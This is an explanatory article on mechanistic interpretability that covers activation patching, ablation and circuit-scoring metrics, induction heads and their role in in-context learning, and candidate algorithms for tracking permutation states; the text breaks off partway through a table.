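# Predicting circuits in trained transformers from theory and confirming them by causal intervention

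## What a circuit is and how an intervention tests one

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Training adjusts its millions or billions of numerical weights until it predicts text well, but no one writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that procedure from the weights and the network's internal activity, usually by identifying circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation, such as working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving a gift. Some researchers find circuits by searching a trained model for the parts that matter to a behaviour. Others use theory to predict a circuit from the architecture or the demands of the task, and then look for it. Both groups usually test their hypotheses by changing something inside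 the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is its top prediction for the next token.

Between input and output the model keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output back in, so the stream after layer $i$ is

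$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into logits. Since layers only ever add, the final vector is a plain sum of everything the components wrote. Apart from a rescaling step, researchers can therefore attribute shares of a logit to individual components.

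Attention heads move information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that turns up in much of this literature, has 12 of them in each of its 12 layers. A head does two separable jobs. Its QK circuit (for query and key) settles where the head looks, and its OV circuit (for output and value) settles what the head copies from there. In symbols,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j.$$

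Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and the four $W$ matrices are the head's learned weights. Row $i$ of the attention pattern $A$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to each earlier position $j$. The softmax makes these weights positive and makes them sum to one. "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" are fixed terms for the two halves of one head, narrower than the general sense of "circuit". Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so an experimenter can replace one head's output without changing the others in that layer.

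The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back into the stream. Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLPs because they had had much less success understanding MLPs. Much of the later circuit work also focuses mainly on heads.

### A subgraph and a claim about it

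A run of the model forms a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the paths by which one component's output reaches another. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their nodes were attention heads, but researchers can choose what counts as a node. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used single MLP neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

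A subgraph on its own is a fairly weak hypothesis, because two quite different algorithms could run on the same components and connections. Automated search methods find the relevant subgraph but leave open what its components do, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. To make predictions from a circuit, we also need a claim about what each component computes. For the sentence about Mary and John, one such claim is that certain late heads attend to the names in the sentence and copy the name they attend to into the output.

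The work follows a cycle of four steps. First, the researcher derives a candidate circuit from the weights, the task or earlier findings. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, were found by analyzing weights. Second, the researcher states the candidate's signature, the pattern of results that should appear if the candidate is right and that a rival would not produce. Third, the researcher locates the candidate's parts in a trained model, and fourth, intervenes on them and compares the results with the signature. If they don't match, the researcher returns to the first step or divides the network into parts differently. Sharkey and colleagues complain that most papers present only the final description, and that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

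Attention patterns are easier to collect than evidence from intervention, but they reflect only the QK half of a head and don't show what the head writes. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found three heads that attend strongly to the correct name and copy it into the output, which they called Name Mover Heads. They also found two heads that attend in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Attention patterns alone would not have distinguished these two heads from the other three.

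Probes have a related weakness. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the grammatical number of the subject, from a model's activations (the numbers that its components output during a run). A successful probe proves that the information is present, but the model may never use it. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) suggests that probes' inability to show whether a model uses the information helped push the field towards interventions, which became popular from about 2020. An intervention measures an indirect effect. A researcher records any measure of the output on a normal run, records it again with one internal component set to a different value, and subtracts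 the new measurement from the old.

### Activation patching

The different value usually comes from running the same model on another input, a method called activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. On the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter stores its activations. On the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in". On the patched run, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the stored value. If "Paris" is now more likely than on the corrupted run, that component carries information that affects the answer.

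The usual yardstick is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one (here "Paris" minus "Rome"). Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts it on a common scale:

$$\text{patching score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean run and −1.0 on the corrupted run, where the model prefers "Rome". Patching one head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises the difference to 2.0. The score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so this activation restores three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the difference, and a score of 1 means it restored the whole gap. Scores can fall outside this range, and a head that writes against the right answer gets a negative score.

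In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to other metrics, partly because components that raise both answers' logits equally don't affect it. But they warn that a patch that only damages the model can look helpful. In the invented example, if a patch damages the computation so badly that "Paris" and "Rome" get equal logits, the logit difference rises from −1.0 to 0 and the score is 0.25, though the patch has restored nothing. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the damage.

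The choice of corrupted prompt matters at least as much, because patching finds only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Swapping one landmark for another finds components that process the landmark, while swapping an English prompt for its Italian translation finds components that process the language and may miss those that recall the city. A head that encodes "the answer is a city" does the same thing for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so patching between those two prompts won't reveal it, even if the model depends on it heavily.

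### Restoring and corrupting

The procedure described so far, called denoising, puts clean values into a corrupted run. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run. The two methods are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

Suppose two heads feed a later component, and the logit difference is again 3.0 when that component receives the input it needs and −1.0 when it doesn't. The heads may be redundant, so that either one is enough (an OR), or the component may need both (an AND). In each case, the experimenter patches one head at a time.

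| | Restore one head in the corrupted run | Corrupt one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Two redundant heads (OR) | −1.0 rises to 3.0: detected | stays at 3.0: missed |
| Two jointly required heads (AND) | stays at −1.0: missed | 3.0 falls to −1.0: detected |

If two heads are redundant, restoring either one recovers the behaviour, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other still works. If both heads are required, restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If the heads add their contributions, either intervention is enough to detect both heads.

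Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two together. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as important, while denoising identifies only the neuron. A late component's clean activation already reflects the computation of everything before it, so restoring the neuron is "sufficient" to restore the answer even though the neuron could not have computed it by itself.

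Redundancy of the OR kind occurs in trained models. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, took over. Backups in real models tend to compensate only partly, so removing the original head still has a measurable effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, leaving the original head's measured effect at roughly a third of its true size. The backups themselves are harder to detect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways of ranking heads in GPT-2 small as likely backups, scored by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking by removing heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the method of removal, while ranking by removing them in combination scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

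Trying every combination is impractical for large sets, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small already make 10,296 pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose running both noising and denoising and comparing the results. They assign connections found only by noising to ANDs and those found only by denoising to ORs, and they classify connections found by both as additive. They tested this sorting on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection from a supposed OR did little damage, but the way they had selected the ORs nearly guaranteed this. The result for ANDs is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one, as expected for an AND. The ORs also linked heads with the same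 function, while the ANDs linked heads with different functions.

### What to put in place of a removed part

Testing a whole circuit requires removing every component outside it. Removing a component is called ablation, and there is no neutral way to do it, because some value must replace the component's output and the choice of value can affect the result. Ablation has three common forms.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and turned to mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Every sentence in their task repeats a name, and the model uses that repetition as a clue. Averaging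 over those sentences would have preserved the clue, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with its value from another input, so it amounts to noising. The component then outputs something it does produce on some inputs, and Heimersheim and Nanda favour this approach partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal range of activity. Besides removing information, it adds information from the other input. A head given its value from the Colosseum prompt pushes the model towards "Rome", whereas the same head given its mean value would contribute little.

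Mean ablation is open to three objections: the average may be a value the component never takes, its effects on performance are hard to predict, and it removes variation the model may need. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists these objections but still uses mean ablation, because it gave much more complete circuits than activation patching. This is probably because two similar prompts share a lot of information, and patching between them leaves that information in place. None of the three forms is safe by default, because each changes the inputs to the remaining parts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the worse of two circuits can get the better score as a result.

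### Scoring a whole circuit

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it with a formula of the same shape as the patching score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is usually the logit difference, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit running alone and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. If the full model reaches 3.0, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 2.4, faithfulness is 0.8. (Wang and colleagues used the plain difference between model and circuit, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

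A circuit can have a faithfulness score of 1 and still omit heads that affect the model's output. Suppose the helpful heads in a model contribute +6 to the logit difference and the opposing heads contribute −3, for a total of 3. A circuit with helpful heads that contribute only +3, and no opposing heads, also reaches 3, so its faithfulness is 1.

Redundancy can also make the faithfulness score misleading. If a model contains two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which does the job, then $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism. The completeness criterion is meant to catch this. Wang and colleagues require the circuit and the model to behave alike after the same components are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference and $\setminus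 K$ means "with $K$ removed". Taking $K = C_1$ exposes the missing half, because the circuit is now empty and the model still works. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers sample them. Arora and colleagues use a version that takes less compute and tests whether the circuit is necessary, whereas faithfulness tests whether it is sufficient. They ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model running, and compute the same ratio as for faithfulness, which should ideally be 0.

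Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. For each component $v$ in $C$, there must be some subset $K$ of the other components for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so that removing $v$ makes a difference once $K` has been removed. The condition need hold for only some $K$ because components can be redundant. In the circuit that contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing a head from $C_1$ changes nothing until $C_2$ has also been removed.

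These criteria conflict when a search must also keep the circuit small. Chen and colleagues work out that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness keeps every member of an AND but only one member of each OR. The smallest circuit that does best on the completeness test that needs less computation keeps every member of an OR but only one member of each AND. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore tend to discard one of two redundant heads, and which one it discards can depend only on the order in which it tried them.

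## Induction heads: a circuit derived from the weights

If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues multiplied together the weight matrices of small transformers that had attention heads but no MLPs to work out how such a head operates. Without MLPs, and leaving aside the rescaling step, the softmax is the only nonlinear part of the model, so the rest is a product of matrices that a researcher can inspect directly.

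### Expanding the model into paths

A transformer with no layers converts the current token into a vector, then directly into logits. The logits are $W_U W_E t_i$, where $t_i$ is the one-hot vector for the token at position $i$, $W_E$ is the embedding and $W_U$ is the unembedding. They depend only on the current token, so the model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

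One layer of attention adds one term for each head $h$:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j.$$

Each term is a path from an input token to the output, and the logits are the sum over these paths. The product $W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E$ is a table that lists, for every token the head might attend to, how much attending to it raises or lowers the logit of every next token. A second product, $W_E^T W_Q^{hT} W_K^h W_E$, gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. Together, the two tables describe triples of an earlier token, the current token and the next one, such as "keep … in mind". Elhage and colleagues call these triples skip-trigrams, and they describe a one-layer model as a collection of skip-trigrams plus the statistics of adjacent tokens.

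Splitting the triples between two tables causes a particular kind of error. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV circuit has no access to the current token. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the tables of trained models.

The skip-trigram description is slightly simplified. The softmax makes the attention paid to one earlier token depend on all the others, so a head's effect is an exact sum of table entries only if the attention pattern is held fixed. The tables are also far too large for anyone to read, since a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each one about 2.5 billion entries.

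A one-layer model can copy tokens. In one of these models, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the logit of whatever token they attended to. But a single layer can't perform induction. To continue A B … A with B, a head must attend to B because A came before it. A head in the first layer computes its attention score from only the current token, the earlier token and their positions, and B's embedding contains no information about A.

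### Two heads in sequence

A head in the second layer can read what first-layer heads wrote to the residual stream. It can use this output in its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Induction in their models relies on K-composition.

Given the sequence A B C A, the model should predict B next. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at position 2 then contains both B and a record that A came before it. The induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, A, its keys from the records of preceding tokens, and its values from the tokens themselves.

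| Position | Token, which supplies the value | Preceding token, which supplies the key | Match with the query A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | start marker | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 (current) | A | C | no |

The head therefore attends to position 2. If the score there is 6 and the scores at the start marker and the other three positions are 0 (invented numbers), the softmax gives position 2 about 99% of the attention. The head's OV circuit then copies the value from there, which raises the logit of B. Position 1 contains A itself but gets almost no attention, because its key does not encode A.

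In the algebra, this mechanism is a single term of the second-layer head's attention score between positions $i$ and $j$:

$$t_i^T M\, t_{j-1}, \qquad M = W_E^T W_Q^T W_K\, W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} W_E.$$

The matrices marked "prev" belong to the previous-token head, and the others belong to the induction head. $M$ compares the current token with the token before position $j$. For induction, it should give high scores when the two tokens are the same.

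### Checking the derivation

The derivation predicts that when a sequence of random tokens repeats, the head should attend from each token to the one that followed its previous occurrence. The matrix $M$ should match tokens with themselves, and the head's OV product should copy. An ordinary one-layer model should contain no such head.

Elhage and colleagues arrived at this account by combining algebra with observations of a trained model. They first measured how strongly each second-layer head read from each first-layer head, and found several second-layer heads that took their keys from a first-layer head attending mainly to the previous token. They also looked at attention patterns on the opening of a Harry Potter book. They then tested the heads on random tokens, which is harder because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads attended where the theory predicted.

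They used eigenvalues to test matching and copying. An eigenvector of the OV product is a combination of tokens that the product only scales, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. Random matrices have positive and negative eigenvalues in equal numbers. For all the induction heads, both $M$ and the OV product had overwhelmingly positive ones. The researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee this result, because strong composition need not be positive. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits, so the result is evidence only of copying on average.

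They later found a bug in their measure of composition. The link to the previous-token head remained after they fixed it, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is therefore a simplification even for the model it was derived from.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, quantified the simplification in a comment published with the follow-up study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). His team replaced each head's attention scores in a two-layer model with idealized ones and compared the result with ablating the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, recovered about 65%, and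 allowing for matches two tokens long added another 10%. The textbook algorithm does not account for the remaining quarter or so of the induction head's contribution, which researchers later examined more rigorously with causal scrubbing, a method for testing complete hypotheses.

Other models produce the same behaviour in other ways. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a mechanism that uses Q-composition. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. The induction head's attention pattern would look the same under either mechanism, so we can't identify a model's circuit from the pattern alone. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, induction heads rely on another group of heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025)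 calls these context matching heads and reports that zeroing them reduced both the model's accuracy and the accuracy of its induction heads' attention. Zeroing the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces a statistical version of the circuit, in which the second layer attends to every position that followed an earlier occurrence of the current state. The head can then estimate how often each successor occurs, whereas the basic version copies one of them.

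### The 2022 study

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to predict later text, with no change to its weights. They measured it as the average loss (prediction error) at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Because they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs, they defined the heads by behaviour. On repeated sequences of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit.

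"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models over the course of training. In every model with at least two layers, in-context learning appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The gap between the loss early in the text and the loss late in the text rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. (A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on, as a geometric average.) Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. In the one-layer model, no induction heads formed and in-context learning hardly developed.

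The changes in individual predictions also fit. In the Harry Potter passage, the model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which recurs, and worse at "Mrs Potter", which comes after two uses of "Mrs Dursley". This mistake is expected from a copying mechanism. But the timing is only a correlation. Except for one set of small models with different data, all the models were trained on the same tokens in the same order, and other kinds of head could have formed in the same period.

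The smeared-key experiment is a better test because the researchers changed the architecture on the basis of the theory. If induction needs two layers only so that keys can carry the preceding token, then supplying that token directly should make one layer enough. They gave each head a trainable number $\alpha$ and mixed each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

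where $\sigma$ squeezes $\alpha$ into the range from 0 to 1. In-context learning then developed in one-layer models, and in two-layer models it came earlier than before. Both results match the prediction. They show that a key containing the previous token is what one-layer models lack, although smearing would help any other mechanism that needs the same ingredient. Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with only one and two layers and rated the experiment as weak evidence about large models.

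They also ran more than 50,000 ablations on trained small models, removing one head at a time. They zeroed each head's contribution to later outputs but left its influence on later attention patterns in place, so the method can't reveal the importance of a previous-token head, which acts through a later head's attention pattern. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score. This score measures how much better the model predicts late in the text than early, so it rises if removing a head harms early predictions more than late ones.

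Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* points out that in-context learning in these models could also come from interactions between MLPs and attention layers, which removing a head would also disrupt. The researchers considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads play a primary role in in-context learning in these models. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which had 13 million to 13 billion parameters, because the computation required grows faster than model size.

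The evidence for the largest models consisted of examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test and also attended to the matching word when a text appeared in English, French and German. Another learned to classify lines such as "April fish" and "grey bird" by their pattern, and placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These cases make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but they don't measure how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence as follows.

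| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" bases its claim about large models partly on extrapolation. All the available measurements looked alike in small and large models, with no sign that the mechanism changed at some size. The most serious alternative the paper considers is that large models, which have many more heads, form other kinds of composition during the same phase change, and that these together matter more than induction.

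### How much in-context learning do induction heads explain?

Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several examples of a task ("Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:") and the model must answer the next one. Olsson and colleagues knew this but measured the fall in loss instead, because it is more general. Their measure barely changes with scale, and a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model both score about 0.4 nats. Since large models are far better at few-shot tasks, the score must miss most of what makes them better.

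The best evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot learning in large models comes from Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. When they ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell substantially. In Llama-3-8B, removing a random 1% of heads lowered performance on the binary tasks by no more than 5.8%. This controls for the number of heads removed, but the high-scoring heads could still matter because of something they do other than induction.

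Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified function-vector heads as another candidate mechanism for in-context learning. These heads carry a compact encoding of the task that the examples demonstrate. To find them, researchers average a head's output over normal prompts for a task and patch this average into prompts with shuffled answers. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task. Across 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top function-vector heads and the top induction heads were mostly different, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. Yet the two scores were correlated, and the top heads of each type typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other type's score.

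Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. If the two kinds of head simply shared one function, sparing the overlap should have weakened both effects. On the loss measure, ablating induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank with scale. Much of the disagreement with the 2022 study therefore comes from measuring two different abilities under one name.

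*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of induction head. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but not its ability to translate or produce synonyms. Ablating the concept heads did the reverse. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated word for word. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since both kinds of head can copy them. In Pythia-6.9b, the results for token heads were less clear. The translating head of 2022 may well be a concept head, in which case its success is little evidence about token-by-token induction.

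Induction might still matter indirectly, as a stage that training has to pass through. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change over during training, and none go the other way. They suggested that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a version of this idea by training a billion-parameter model with less reason to copy. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the repeat out of the training loss. This removed 31.7% of tokens. (Other researchers have intervened on the same circuit by clamping its parts or reweighting the training data.)

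After 5,000 training steps, the altered model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, against 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that dropped the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the loss of copying. At the end of training, the altered model still averaged 19.5% on 34 few-shot tasks whose answers had to be produced rather than copied, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples in the prompt never contained the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The altered model acquired these abilities at about the same time as the ordinary model and without the abrupt phase change.

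This is strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't require the phase change, at least for these tasks and at this model size. It doesn't show that few-shot learning can develop without any induction heads, because one head in the altered model still scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Accuracies were also low, so induction could still matter on harder tasks or in larger models.

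*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) still cites the 2022 argument that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning, and counts Crosbie and Shutova's ablations as support. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) more carefully ties the causal result to the attention-only model and describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex. On present evidence, induction heads account for nearly all in-context learning, as measured by loss, in small attention-only models, and are vital for verbatim copying in several large models. The claim that they drive most few-shot learning in large models has not held up well.

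### What an induction score measures

Many of these studies choose their heads by an induction score, also called a prefix-matching score. The researcher feeds the model a random sequence $r_1 \dots r_s$ twice and averages the attention that the head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^h_{s+i,\;i+1}.$$

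A score of 1 means that the head always attends where an induction head should. But the score is calculated only from the attention pattern, so it doesn't test the OV circuit. Şahin and colleagues found that six of the ten highest-scoring heads in their altered model lowered the logit of the token they attended to, as did two of the top ten in the ordinary model. Some heads in Llama models also have misleading induction scores.

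A causal score avoids this problem. Feucht and colleagues patched each head's output from a prompt with a repeated sequence into one without the repetition, and measured how much more likely the right token became. In Llama-2-7b, this score had a correlation of 0.63 with the attention-based one, which is high enough for a first search but too low for deciding what any single head does. A head that copies random tokens may still contribute nothing to a few-shot task.

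In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads directly. They mixed short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into the early training of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, keeping total compute the same. In the two smaller models, strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the one trained only on natural text had the higher early peaks in induction score and did best on simple function tasks, such as capitalizing a word.

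They then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. In the billion-parameter model trained on natural text, this lowered the score on the function tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for ablating the same number of random heads. In the model given copying practice, the falls were 14.5% and 2.6%. At 0.13 billion parameters, the two models differed more: ablating induction heads lowered the score by 22.6% in the natural-text model and 4.9% in the model given copying practice. However, removing random heads from the smaller natural-text model raised its score by 17%, so the comparison is noisy for the smallest models. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it. Their ablations did not exclude function-vector heads, however, so some of the damage they attribute to induction may come from heads that serve both functions.

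## Predictions derived from the task: state tracking and Bayesian prediction

The account of induction heads began with the weights of trained models. Researchers can also begin with the task, working out what an accurate predictor has to compute and how a stack of transformer layers could compute it. They have done this for two kinds of task in which the model must track a state that changes along the sequence. The first is composing permutations, where the input determines the current state exactly and there are several rival theoretical algorithms for computing it. The second is predicting a noisy process, where the input gives only evidence about the state and the best estimate follows from probability theory. Researchers tested the permutation algorithms by patching from the start, but most of the evidence on noisy processes before 2026 came from probes and from the shape of the activations.

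### Four algorithms for composing permutations

A permutation is a reordering of a fixed set of objects. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to output the objects' current order. Three objects have six possible orders, and five have 120.

The number of objects matters because of a result in complexity theory. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its gates can count how many of their inputs are on. The class NC¹ contains the problems that a circuit of simpler gates can solve if its depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC¹, such as simulating a finite automaton, reduces to composing permutations of five objects. Unless TC⁰ and NC¹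 are equal, no fixed-depth circuit with counting gates can compose these permutations for sequences of every length. Three objects are easier because every reordering of them is a rotation, possibly combined with a swap, and a swap only reverses the direction of the rotations. A fixed-depth circuit can therefore track whether the number of swaps is odd and count the rotations modulo 3.

Li and colleagues proposed four candidate algorithms. The sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer, so the answer at position $t$ is ready only after about $t$ layers. The parallel algorithm uses a shortcut like the one for three objects and processes the whole sequence in a fixed number of layers.

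The associative algorithm exploits the fact that the brackets in a product of permutations can go anywhere. Each layer joins two neighbouring stretches of the sequence:

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1},$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is what position $t$ holds after layer $l$, and products run from left to right. Position $t$ then holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ permutations, or of all of them once it has reached the start.

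Three objects start in the order ABC. L swaps the first two, R swaps the last two, and the sequence is L R L R L L R L. The table shows the stretch that each even-numbered position covers and the effect of that stretch.

| | Position 2 | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 1–2: first object to the end | 3–4: first to the end | 5–6: no change | 7–8: last object to the front |
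| After layer 2 | 1–2: as before | 1–4: last to the front | 3–6: first to the end | 5–8: last to the front |
| After layer 3 | 1–2: as before | 1–4: as before | 1–6: last to the front | 1–8: first to the end |

The final order is BCA, the same order we get by applying the eight swaps one at a time. The last position covers two permutations after one layer, four after two and eight after three, so 100 permutations need seven layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes the same pairing scheme for a simpler problem, working out whether a count is odd or even.

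A permutation is even or odd according to the number of swaps needed to make it. The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the whole product by counting the odd permutations, which takes a fixed number of layers. In the example, all eight permutations are odd, so the product is even and must be ABC, BCA or CAB. An associative scan then supplies the information needed to choose among these three. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for solving the problem this way.

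### Signatures and results

Li and colleagues used prefix patching to tell the candidates apart. This form of denoising restores one layer's activations at every position up to a chosen one. The corrupted sequence differs from the clean one only in its first permutation. In the eight-permutation example, the final answer depends on position 1 before the first layer, position 2 after layer 1, position 4 after layer 2 and position 8 after layer 3. The restored prefix must extend at least to that position, so its minimum length doubles at each layer.

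They also trained probes to read the current state and its parity at each layer. The predictions were as follows.

| Algorithm | Clean prefix needed to restore the answer | State probe | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
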